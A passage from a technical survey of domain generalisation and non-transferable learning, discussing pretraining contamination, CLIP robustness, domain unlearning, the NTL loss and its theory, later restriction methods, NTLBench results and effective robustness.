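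Pretrained models won in five groups. A classical method ranked first on electricity, and no method was distinguishable from any other on exchange rates. The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model had 28% lower error than the best classical method. (Its error was only 11% lower than that of a small neural network trained on the page-view series themselves.)

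Wikipedia page views also dominate the pretraining data of TimesFM, Google's family of forecasting models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore ranked the six pretrained models against each other on every series. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places ahead of Amazon's Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 ahead elsewhere. Both families forecast the same series, so differences in difficulty between domains can't by themselves explain the larger lead on Wikipedia.

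The evidence is only suggestive. The effect is small, it concerns one domain, and TimesFM's design might suit the sudden bursts in Wikipedia traffic. On monthly page views, which are also in TimesFM's pretraining data, one Chronos model and a model from a third family ranked slightly ahead of both TimesFM models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the finding an association. Their logical point does not depend on the size of the effect. A later test date rules out memorisation of the test observations, but a model can still benefit from years of earlier data of the same kind.

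"Unseen" can therefore mean at least three things:

| Sense | What the training data exclude | Example | What can still help the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen example | The test items and their near-copies | CLIP after the 2023 deletions | Other items in the same style |
| Unseen period | Everything after a certain date | Forecasts for 2026 | Earlier data of the same kind |
| Unseen domain | Everything of that kind | CLIP trained on natural images only | Related domains and general features |

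Only a test on an unseen domain supports a claim of domain generalisation. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) draws similar distinctions for language models, separating exact copies of test questions, rewordings with the same meaning, and "domain-level" contamination, where training and test questions come from the same distribution. This last category requires more than a shared style. It includes training on a random half of a benchmark and testing on the other half, as in an ordinary machine learning split.

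According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), benchmark developers often keep some test questions private and update them over time. These measures test a model on examples it hasn't seen, perhaps from a period its training data doesn't cover, but they don't make the subject matter new to it.

### Broad coverage as a route to robustness

Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation to new domains. This is a fair criticism of claims about generalisation, but including a domain in the training data can still be a good way to make a model robust. Someone who needs a model to classify sketches usually has no reason to mind that it trained on them. In the 2024 experiment, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point and more than doubled it on renditions.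 The average gains from specialised methods in DomainBed were far smaller.

Training on more varied domains can also improve accuracy on domains that the training data leave out. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training on natural images alone, 30.1% when they added clip art, paintings and other styles but no sketches, and 44.3% when the training data also included sketches of the tested classes. Adding the other styles therefore closed about 43% of the gap between the lowest and highest accuracy. However, none of the mixtures produced good results on Quickdraw, a set of rough doodles.

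Partial coverage can even reduce accuracy. When the training data included sketches of only some classes, accuracy on sketches of the other classes was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

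How well a model learned something in pretraining also matters. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) scored each DomainBed image by how closely CLIP's embedding of the image matched its embedding of the correct label before fine-tuning. This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than whether LAION contained a similar picture. CLIPood, a recent method, reached 84.7% accuracy on high-scoring images and 57.1% on low-scoring ones, while ordinary training reached 71.1% and 47.0%.

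Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones. The drop in accuracy on poorly aligned images somewhat overstates this reliance on pretraining, because those images are also harder in general. Even a model trained on the target domain fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. The evidence is clearer for wildlife photographs, where CLIPood scored 19.9% on the poorly aligned images and a model trained on the target domain scored 83.2%. The specialised methods still have some value beyond pretraining, since the best of them beat ordinary training by about ten points on the poorly aligned images.

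If robustness comes largely from coverage, a high average on familiar benchmarks gives little information about performance in specialised domains like these. One response is to test models on images that are unlikely to exist on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual test distortions, blur, noise and compression faults, already occur in LAION. It introduces six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. By a standard measure of distance between image features, the new test set was further from LAION than the older test set was (about 70 against 40). The best models still matched or outperformed the best human observers, which is some evidence that robustness can extend to unfamiliar distortions.

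Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, proposed testing CLIP on 33 varied datasets after fine-tuning it on ImageNet. They gave each dataset an out-of-distribution score, the average of an image part and a text part. The image part measures how unusual the pictures are compared with ImageNet's. The text part is the total probability CLIP gives to the dataset's own class names when choosing among those and ImageNet's together. The combined score correlated with the improvement from fine-tuning at −0.76, the text part alone at −0.61 and the image part at only −0.10, so unfamiliar classes seem to have mattered more than unfamiliar styles.

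This test is demanding, but its score measures distance from ImageNet, not from CLIP's pretraining data. A dataset can be far from ImageNet and still be common on the web. On the most distant datasets, every method that retrained the whole model did worse than CLIP did without fine-tuning. That could be because fine-tuning damaged useful knowledge from pretraining, rather than because the domains were new to CLIP.

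Ordinary test images are enough to show whether a model works on sketches, but testing whether it will work on a domain that nobody collected requires holding out a whole domain and knowing what was in the pretraining data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call for benchmarks of this kind, but commercial developers often don't disclose their data, and outsiders then can't verify that a domain is unseen.

### Blocking a domain the model already recognises

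Pretraining on web data also means that restricting transfer requires removing more ability. An ordinary network trained on MNIST already performs poorly on SVHN, so there is little for a restriction to remove. A CLIP model can already recognise objects in sketches, so an owner who wants to block sketches has to suppress that ability. For NTL in general, this difference is inferred from the evidence on pretraining. Experiments on domain unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop recognising a chosen domain, test it more directly.

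In *Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Kawamura, Goto and colleagues (2025) first tried the obvious method, training CLIP to answer correctly on the permitted domains and to spread its probability evenly over all classes on the blocked one. With one of OfficeHome's four domains blocked, the model still classified about 60% of that domain's images correctly. The researchers attribute this to CLIP giving an object similar features in every style, which makes it hard to change the response to one style alone.

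An added loss makes the domains easier to tell apart, partly by maximising the MMD that adaptation methods minimise. It lowered accuracy on the blocked domain to 48%. Also adjusting the model's prompts (extra trainable inputs) to each image lowered that accuracy to 36%, with 78% on the permitted domains. Guessing among the 65 classes would give less than 2%, so the model kept much of its ability on the blocked domain. The method trains only added components and leaves CLIP's original weights unchanged, so anyone who could remove these components would presumably recover the original model.

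A block may also fail to cover classes that were missing from its training data. Udupa, Harandi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Unlearning*, trained blocks on a quarter of OfficeHome's classes and tested them on all the classes. Kawamura and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on the blocked domain to 22%, but accuracy on the permitted domains also fell, to 28%. Udupa and colleagues' own method, which changes only weights that matter more for the blocked domain, had 63% accuracy on the permitted domains but still had 53% on the blocked one. With training examples of every class, its accuracy was 75% on the permitted domains and 25% on the blocked one. Blocking also lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63% to between 49% and 57%, depending on which DomainNet style was blocked.

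Son and colleagues used unlearning to simulate a CLIP model that had never trained on images like DomainNet's. They trained the image encoder until a classifier had difficulty telling DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other captioned images to preserve CLIP's general abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%. An owner who used this method to block transfer to sketches, and tested it only on DomainNet, could easily overestimate how well it works on other sketches.

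## Non-transferable learning by making features depend on the domain

Non-transferable learning (NTL) builds the restriction into training, unlike domain unlearning, which removes an ability from a finished model. The original method, by Wang and colleagues, penalises correct answers on the target domain and pushes source and target features apart by maximising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them, which some adaptation methods minimise.

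### The objective

Let L_S be the average loss on labelled source images and L_T the average loss on labelled target images. Both use the KL divergence between label and prediction. With the published settings, training minimises

L = L_S − min(1, 0.1 · L_T · D), where D = min(1, 0.1 · MMD²)

and the MMD compares source features with target features. (Wang and colleagues write the prediction before the label in the KL divergence. That order would make the loss infinite for almost any prediction, so they presumably intend the usual one.)

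Suppose the model gives the true digit a probability of 0.9 on source images and 0.1 on target images, and MMD² is 1.37, as for the well-separated points in the earlier example. Then L_S is 0.105, L_T is 2.30 and D is 0.137. The subtracted term is 0.1 × 2.30 × 0.137 = 0.032, so L is about 0.074. If the probability of the true digit on target images falls to 0.001, L_T rises to 6.91 and L falls to about 0.011.

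Wang and colleagues first considered subtracting only the target loss. They rejected this because training might change mainly the classifier Ω and leave the feature extractor Φ almost unchanged. Someone with a few labelled target images could then retrain Ω and recover the target accuracy. Including the MMD is meant to make training change Φ too. Because the target loss and the MMD are multiplied, their product lowers the training loss only if the domains' features differ and the model does not classify the target perfectly.

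The caps are needed because the target loss has no upper limit. Without them, the model could keep lowering L by becoming more confident in wrong target answers, even if its source accuracy suffered. Once the subtracted term reaches its cap, only the source loss affects training. As printed, however, the caps are very loose. MMD² with this kernel cannot exceed 2, so D cannot exceed 0.2 and its cap never applies. The outer cap applies only once L_T reaches at least 50, which means a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰ for the true digit.

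The method is not very sensitive to its two scaling factors, both set to 0.1. When Wang and colleagues varied each from 0.01 to 0.5, with MNIST as the source and USPS as the target, accuracy stayed between 97.6% and 99.3% on MNIST and between 14.2% and 14.5% on USPS.

### Does the theory support the objective?

Wang and colleagues justify the loss with information theory. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero if the two are independent, and 1 bit if a determines which of two equally likely values b takes. Here x is the image, y its label, z its features and n its domain. Wang and colleagues aim to raise I(z; n), so that the features depend on the domain. Domain generalisation methods based on invariant features are designed to lower it.

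The argument starts with Proposition 1:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n),

where the last term is the information that features carry about the label within a domain, averaged over the domains. The proof is short. The network computes z from x alone, so z cannot tell us more about the label and domain together than it does about the image: I(z; y, n) ≤ I(z; x). The left side equals I(z; n) + I(z; y | n), and rearranging gives the proposition.

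The proposition is correct, but it gives only an upper bound on I(z; n). Making the features less informative about target labels lowers I(z; y | n) and so raises the bound, other things being equal, but I(z; n) itself need not rise.

For example, suppose there are two equally common classes, equal numbers of images from each domain, and a model with a single feature that is 0 or 1. At first the feature matches the label in both domains, so I(z; x) and I(z; y | n) are both 1 bit and the ceiling is 0. Training then changes the feature on target images to record whether the background is light or dark, which are equally likely and unrelated to the label. I(z; y | n) falls to half a bit, and the ceiling rises to half a bit. But the feature is still 0 for half of the images in each domain, so I(z; n) is still 0. The model is now perfect on the source and no better than chance on the target, although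 its feature on its own does not show which domain an image comes from.

Theorem 1, which is meant to connect the proposition to the loss, states that I(z; y) decreases when the loss between prediction ŷ and label y increases. The proof assumes that information passes from the features to the prediction and from there to the label, which would give I(z; y) ≤ I(ŷ; y). But the network computes the prediction from the features, which can lose information about the label but not add any, so I(z; y) ≥ I(ŷ; y). A model that classifies every target 3 as an 8 and every target 8 as a 3 has a very high loss, yet its features still determine the label completely.

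Hong, Xiang and Liu's survey of non-transferable learning (NTL) describes DSO, a method that trains the model to give wrong labels on the target domain by a fixed rule, such as adding one to the true label. If the training works perfectly, accuracy on the target domain is zero, but anyone who notices the rule can recover the true labels by subtracting one from each answer.

Theorem 2, the most useful part of the argument, states that I(z; n) increases as the MMD rises towards its maximum, provided that the domains have the same number of samples and each domain's features lie symmetrically around their centre. Symmetry is a strong assumption, since a classifier's features usually form a separate cluster for each class. The conclusion is still plausible, because I(z; n) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the domains' features no longer overlap. In an experiment on MNIST, Wang and colleagues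 estimated I(z; n) with a classifier that predicted the domain from the features, and the estimate rose during training.

The features probably do come to depend on the domain, but this is because the loss directly separates the features of different domains. A large distance between those features does not force the model to fail on the target domain. The theory gives a reason to try this loss, but the evidence that it works is experimental.

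### Results on digits

Wang and colleagues tested all 20 ordered pairs from five sets of digits: MNIST, USPS, SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN-D, which has synthetic digits on cluttered backgrounds. Target accuracy fell to between 6.8% and 19.1%, and source accuracy fell by one to two percentage points. The largest drop was for the pair MNIST-M to MNIST. Other researchers have since used the same pair, so their results can be roughly compared.

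| Method and experiment | Source accuracy, MNIST-M (%) | Target accuracy, MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NTL, original experiment | 91.3 → 89.2 | 97.0 → 11.7 |
| NTL, rerun for the H-NTL study | 94.3 → 88.3 | 97.5 → 8.5 |
| H-NTL | 94.3 → 93.1 | 97.5 → 9.9 |
| CUTI | 95.4 → 95.4 | 98.4 → 9.5 |

(The first figure in each cell is for ordinary training. H-NTL and CUTI are later methods.)

All four experiments reduced target accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. The drop in source accuracy varied more. For NTL, it was about two points in the original experiment and six in the rerun.

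A model whose accuracy is no better than guessing may be giving most images the same label rather than answering at random. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, write that NTL maps blocked images to a separate cluster of features, to which the classifier often gives a single label. The USPS results seem to fit this description, since accuracy stays within 0.3 points while the scaling factors vary fiftyfold, as one would expect if the model gave nearly every target image the same digit.

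### Blocking domains without data from them

Source-only NTL has no target data, so Wang and colleagues generate some. They train a generative adversarial network. Its generator turns random noise and a chosen label into an image, and its discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones and to predict their labels. After training, the generator produces images that resemble the source data.

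They then freeze the discriminator and train the generator further to minimise

−min(d, MMD²) + classification loss.

The MMD here compares the discriminator's features for real and generated images. The first term moves the generated images away from the source until they reach a set distance d. The second term keeps the intended digit recognisable to the discriminator. Without it, the generator could reach any distance by producing noise.

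Gradient descent would tend to move the images away in the same direction each time. To vary the direction, Wang and colleagues make copies of the generator and freeze a different share of the layers in each. They use five distances, from 0.1 to 0.5, and four directions. The images replace the target data in the NTL loss.

Accuracy fell below 15% in 16 of the 20 digit pairs. The method worked least well from SYN-D to MNIST, where accuracy fell only from 60.4% to 39.2%. The artificial domains may not have covered plain handwriting in that case. But clutter in the source alone cannot explain the result, because the MNIST-M model was also trained on cluttered digits and its accuracy on MNIST fell to 14.7%.

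Transfer is harder to block with photographs. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, reran the source-only method with CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target, two collections of small photographs with matching classes. With images of 32 × 32 pixels, target accuracy was 61.6% after ordinary training and 63.5% after NTL, so NTL did not block transfer. With 64 × 64 pixels, NTL lowered target accuracy from 67.6% to 47.2%.

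H-NTL replaces the generator with image alterations such as blurring, sharpening and inverting bright tones. This lowered target accuracy to 52.7% at the smaller size and 9.8% at the larger. These alterations are simpler than a generator and seem to represent natural differences between photographs better. However, blocking transfer to everything close to the source can also harm performance on slightly altered source images.

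### Proving ownership and authorising data

For ownership verification, the "target" is the source images with a faint patch added. Wang and colleagues create the patch by adding a small value to the red channel of every pixel in an even row or column. Across eight datasets, the patch lowered the accuracy of ordinary models by at most 9.4 percentage points. It lowered the accuracy of NTL models by at least 71 points, so a modest number of test images is enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.

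A fainter patch is less likely to be noticed by a thief, but the model has more difficulty learning it. When Hong, Wang and colleagues weakened the patch on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images, the original NTL method became steadily worse at blocking patched images. H-NTL was slightly affected on STL-10 and not at all on CIFAR-10.

For authorisation, the permitted domain is the source images with the patch, and the blocked domain combines source images without the patch and generated images with and without it. With MNIST as the source, the model classified 98.5% of patched MNIST digits correctly and averaged 13.0% on everything else, including patched digits from the other datasets. Adding the patch to other data therefore usually doesn't make the model accurate on that data. The main exception was the model authorised for patched MNIST-M, which classified 42.7% of patched MNIST digits correctly.

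Wang and colleagues did not try to make the patch hard to forge, so anyone who obtained some authorised images could probably work out the pattern and add it to other images from the source domain. In this form, the patch is better at restricting the kind of data the model works on than at restricting who uses it.

### What later methods change

The need for target labels is a limitation. *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (Zeng and Lu, 2022) removes it with a method called UNTL, whose training objective has no target loss term. The objective rewards a larger MMD, up to a cap, and adds a domain classifier that predicts from the features which domain a text comes from. The feature extractor is trained to make this classifier more accurate.

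The tests of UNTL used the language model BERT on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The five domains were magazine articles, telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Ordinary training gave between 71.6% and 80.4% accuracy on unseen domains. UNTL lowered this to between 32.6% and 40.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and reduced source accuracy by about a point on average. NTL with target labels did about as well.

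Zeng and Lu argue that a larger distance loosens the 2010 adaptation theorem's upper bound on target error. But a looser bound doesn't cause errors, so the experiments are again better support than the theory. The experiments suggest that separation was enough here, probably because the classifier had no training on the region where the target features fell. Zeng and Lu also found that the model tended to give every target text the same label, which is consistent with this explanation.

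Other methods keep the target labels and drop the MMD. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Model Barrier* that the MMD ignores classes, so increasing it can disturb features that the model needs on the source. Their method, CUTI, constructs an intermediate domain by rescaling a target image's features using the mean and spread of a source image's features. These statistics are a common measure of visual style, so the result keeps the target's content but is closer to the source in style. Training alternates between penalising correct answers on this intermediate domain and on the target, so the region where the model works should end close to the source.

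CUTI lowered target accuracy on the digits by an average of 55.9 points, compared with 46.5 for NTL, but this overstates CUTI's advantage. The NTL figure comes from the original experiment, in which ordinary models already had lower target accuracy. For models trained on MNIST, that difference accounts for about nine of the 14 points between the two methods. Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried simpler versions of their loss, including one that only subtracts the target loss. Target accuracy was similar for all of them on the three tasks tested, so neither the MMD nor the intermediate domain seems necessary for lowering accuracy. *Say No to Freeloader* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor, CUPI, which adds stored features for each class and further losses that separate the domains' styles.

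H-NTL addresses a different problem, which Hong, Wang and colleagues illustrate with a wildlife park that wants to keep its classifier from working in zoos. In the park's photographs, camels stand in desert and sheep on grass. A model could satisfy the NTL loss by recognising desert and grass, which would work in the park and fail in the zoo, but it would also misclassify a camel standing on grass.

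H-NTL first trains a content encoder to predict the label and a style encoder to predict the domain. The final model then learns to imitate the content classifier's output on source images. On target images, it imitates the output this classifier gives when fed the style instead of the content. Since style should carry little information about the class, these outputs should be useless. This depends on style and class being only weakly related in the target domain. If nearly all the zoo's camels stood on sand, the style of an image would indicate the animal.

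*MAP* (2024) can restrict transfer without source data. It starts from a trained model and learns which parameters to remove because they mainly serve the target domain. One version uses real source images, another generates substitutes for them, and a third uses no real data. According to Hong, Xiang and Liu, MAP uses the model's own predictions as target labels. This is reasonable when the model is already accurate on the target domain, which is also when an owner has most reason to block transfer.

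### NTLBench before any attack

NTLBench, the benchmark that Hong, Xiang and Liu built for their survey, compares five methods on nine datasets. They trained the same small network, VGG-13, on 64 × 64 pixel images and tried five values for each method's settings. The table gives source and target accuracy in per cent for four of the methods on four of the datasets, before any further training.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | OfficeHome | DomainNet | Average source accuracy, all nine datasets |
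|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.7 / 56.0 | 88.2 / 65.7 | 66.4 / 36.9 | 45.6 / 9.9 | 83.0 |
| NTL | 95.6 / 12.2 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 76.3 |
| CUTI | 97.0 / 9.5 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 76.9 |
| H-NTL | 97.5 / 9.6 | 87.2 / 9.9 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 33.3 / 2.1 | 79.0 |
| CUPI | 96.7 / 8.8 | 86.0 / 11.3 | 11.6 / 2.3 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 69.6 |

The methods work well with ten classes. On OfficeHome, which has 65, NTL hardly lowers target accuracy, and the later methods lower it more but also lose source accuracy. On DomainNet, which has 345, NTL reduces source accuracy from 45.6% to 7.6% and target accuracy by 8.5 points. An owner would do better to leave the model unrestricted here, because a normally trained model already misclassifies nine out of ten target images.

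The benchmark's overall score, which is the average of source accuracy and target error, supports this conclusion. On DomainNet, ordinary training scores about 68, H-NTL 65.6 and NTL 53.1. The score somewhat overrates failed models, since one that misclassifies every image in both domains still gets 50.

The collapse may depend partly on the experimental conditions. The study that introduced CUPI reports that it remains effective on OfficeHome and DomainNet, where NTLBench found source accuracies of 11.6% and 0.8%. Hong, Wang and colleagues also had better results for H-NTL on one OfficeHome pair, with 76.4% accuracy on the source (product pictures) and 6.7% on the target (clip art). A larger network or better tuning might therefore preserve more source accuracy. But an owner restricting a model with hundreds of classes cannot assume that settings from digit experiments will work.

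### Unlearning, watermarks and data for one model

Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, whereas NTL aims to make it fail on a domain whether or not it trained on that domain. For example, a network trained only on MNIST-M classifies 97% of MNIST digits correctly. An unlearning method has no MNIST training to remove from this network, but an NTL method still has to lower its MNIST accuracy to about 10%. Domain unlearning for CLIP is closer to NTL despite its name, because it succeeds when accuracy on a chosen domain is low.

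A watermark helps an owner prove that a model was stolen but doesn't stop the thief from using it. *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) therefore classes ownership verification as a passive defence. NTL with a secret patch is one such watermark. Blocking a real target domain is an active defence, since the stolen model works poorly there even if the owner never learns of the theft.

Transfer can also be restricted by changing the data instead of the model. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) alters images so that only one chosen model can use them. A network's first layer usually responds strongly to a few directions of change in its input and hardly at all to many others. The method adds large changes in the directions that barely affect the chosen model's first layer.

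Suppose the chosen model's first layer adds two pixel values, while another model's subtracts the second from the first. Changing the pixels from (2, 3) to (7, −2) leaves the sum at 5 but moves the difference from −1 to 9. On ImageNet, the chosen ResNet-50 classified 80.2% of the altered images correctly, compared with 80.3% of the originals. The accuracy of other models fell to about 0.1%, which is what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

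This technique requires no retraining, but whoever alters the images needs access to the chosen model's weights. It limits which models can use a dataset, whereas NTL limits which data a model works on. It does not protect unaltered copies of the images already in circulation.

### Is restriction adaptation with the sign changed?

UNTL comes closest to literally reversing domain adaptation. It subtracts a multiple of the MMD from the source loss, where the adaptation method DAN adds one. It also has a domain classifier like DANN's but no gradient reversal, so the features become easier to classify by domain rather than harder. Like both adaptation methods, it uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

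H-NTL also provides some experimental support. When Hong, Wang and colleagues removed the part of the loss that trains the model to imitate style on the target, accuracy on clip art was 39.1%, compared with 6.7% with that part included and 31.6% from ordinary training. The same encoders can therefore help or block transfer, depending on what the final model imitates on target images. This is not a fair test of H-NTL as an adaptation method, though, because its encoders were trained with target labels.

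The claim is weaker for methods that act on the output. A network can recognise a target digit and then discard the result in its last layers, in effect following the rule "if the background is plain, answer 0". CUTI's loss allows this solution because it penalises correct target answers without measuring any distance. Wang and colleagues added the MMD because they were concerned about it. Adaptation has no similar shortcut, since knowing that an image comes from the target does not reveal which digit it shows.

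An extension of UNTL shows that a restricted model can have low accuracy on a domain while keeping almost all of its ability there. Zeng and Lu trained a "secret key", a module that adjusts the input before the rest of the network processes it. The module adds 99,000 parameters, about 0.09% of the model. For a model trained on travel guides, accuracy on government documents was 34.4% without the module and 79.2% with it, almost the same as after ordinary training. They trained the module together with the model to make this possible, so the result doesn't prove that every restricted model keeps its ability.

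The two aims also differ in what counts as success. An ordinary MNIST model classifies 33.3% of SVHN digits correctly. Failed adaptation may leave accuracy near that level or lower it somewhat, whereas NTL lowered it to 13.1%. Failed adaptation therefore does not restrict a model, because it leaves most of the model's existing ability on the target domain in place.

Lowering accuracy on the target domain is probably easier than raising it, because adaptation has to match each target class with the right source class, whereas restriction can send every target input to the same wrong place. This would explain why UNTL brought accuracy close to guessing on all 20 pairs of text domains without target labels, while adaptation with the same kind of data often brings little or no gain.

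An owner can check part of the result without labels, by seeing whether the model gives every target image the same answer. If it does, its accuracy is the share of images for which that answer is right. Zeng and Lu point out that this share can be high. If 90% of a hospital's patients are healthy and the blocked model labels every scan "healthy", it is 90% accurate but medically useless.

Hong, Wang and colleagues set a stricter goal than low accuracy. Under their definition of "optimal untransferability", the target features must be statistically independent of both the labels and the source features. No classifier using only these features could do better than guessing from the class proportions. Testing whether a method has reached this goal would require training new classifiers on the features with labelled target data, because the accuracy of the model's own classifier cannot show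 it.

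## Robustness to shift under each aim

Researchers usually report generalisation and restriction as average accuracy on another domain. A model can have a high average and still fail on a particular group of inputs. It may also score well on new data only because it was already more accurate on the original domain.

### Corrupted inputs and worst domains

Accuracy under corruption is easy to measure because testers can add noise or blur to labelled data. Dong and colleagues did this with the HAC action videos. Adding wind noise to the sound lowered the accuracy of every method but one by 0.8 to 4.2 points, and blurring the video lowered accuracy more. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points, while removing the video lowered it by 36.5 to 43.9. Accuracy on clean data was a poor predictor of how methods ranked under corruption, where SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh.

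Tests on corrupted images cannot replace tests on new domains. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that robustness to artificial changes, such as corruption, was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, such as a new collection of photographs.

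Worst-domain accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any test domain. In *Accuracy on the Line*, for example, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) judged classifiers of satellite images by the region of the world where they did worst. On Coloured MNIST, this measure shows that ordinary training (ERM) fails when the link between colour and label reverses, a failure that average accuracy partly hides.

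The gap between worst and median accuracy depends on which domains the benchmark includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes two ways of adding a fourth domain to Coloured MNIST. The gap stayed large when colour usually matched the label in the new domain. It narrowed considerably when colour was usually reversed, presumably because the training data then always included a reversed domain.

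A model's average performance on a domain can hide changes on individual conditions. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) took a model trained on chest X-rays from Maryland and tested it on X-rays from Spain. The AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, averaged 0.79 over five conditions in both places. But it rose from 0.82 in Maryland to 0.91 in Spain for consolidation, and fell from 0.73 to 0.60 for infiltration. Cohen and colleagues point to disagreement about the labels as a possible cause. If so, part of the change would be concept shift and not a fault in how the model processes images.

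### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem of unequal starting points with two models. Model A scores 80% on standard test data and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

To separate robustness from general accuracy, they fit a trend to models trained without any robustness technique. The trend gives an expected shifted accuracy β(x) for each standard accuracy x. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and expected accuracy:

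ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on standard data and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted data. The trend is a straight line once each accuracy p is converted to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose, for illustration, that the shift lowers the log-odds of an ordinary model by 0.6. The expected accuracy is then 68.7% for A and 83.2% for B, so A has an effective robustness of 6.3 points and B one of −7.2.

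A technique can raise effective robustness just by lowering a model's accuracy on standard data. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes. If A had been produced by retraining B with a robustness technique, the technique's relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point, and it would not be worth using.

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary models follow a trend, and in many cases they follow one closely. Miller and colleagues evaluated 1,060 models on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10.2, a later set of photographs of the same ten classes. A straight line explained 99.7% of the variation in their rescaled accuracies. The figure was 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

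Tissue slides were an exception, because accuracy at the hospitals in the training data gave almost no information about accuracy at a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new one.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only technique tested by Taori and colleagues that improved robustness to several natural shifts. The gains were small and inconsistent. A network trained on 11,000 image classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

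Web-scale training has since brought much larger gains in raw accuracy on some shifts. The largest CLIP model that Dong and colleagues tested scored 91.1% on HAC without training on it, about 20 points above the best specialised method and almost as high as a model trained on the target domain. But the same model scored 33.0% on EPIC-Kitchens, far below ERM.

Comparing the effective robustness of models with different training data is difficult because no single test set is the natural baseline for all of them. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the baseline, but less robust when YFCC accuracy was. This is because a model scores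 lower on a baseline test set unlike its training data, which lowers its expected accuracy under shift and makes its actual accuracy look high by comparison.

Predicting shifted accuracy from both baselines together reduced the apparent robustness advantage of ImageNet-trained models on CIFAR-10.2 from 3.9 points to 0.6. The apparent advantage of CLIP models also shrank, so part of it came from the choice of baseline.

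### What the trend can hide

The trend has encouraged the view that misleading features, such as the colour in Coloured MNIST, are rare in practice. If they were common, models that used them would gain accuracy on source data and lose it on shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over the test set conceals this effect.

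Researchers trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the four source collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for subsets of the test images that made this correlation as low as possible. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the test set, it was −0.60, so models that were better on the source collections tended to be worse on these images. They found smaller subsets with a negative correlation in other datasets, covering 25% to 40% of the tissue slides and only 6% of the PACS sketches.

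Several checks suggest that these negative correlations are not just chance, although a search for one will tend to find one. Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed the results on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most misclassified images had a weak one. The X-ray subset is less clearly a recognisable group of patients, since one category of pleural condition made up 68% of it, only slightly more than the 61% in the full test set.

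Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one way for the trend to reverse, so that higher source accuracy goes with lower accuracy under shift. Wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant input features, can be enough to cause this. A network can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and it then makes more errors when those features change.

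*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a test set with a clean positive trend probably contains no harmful change in the misleading features, so it cannot show whether a method avoids them. Most of the leading datasets in the paper's audit have such a trend. This may partly explain why ERM does so well on them, and it limits what effective robustness on them can establish.

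### Adversarial robustness and transfer

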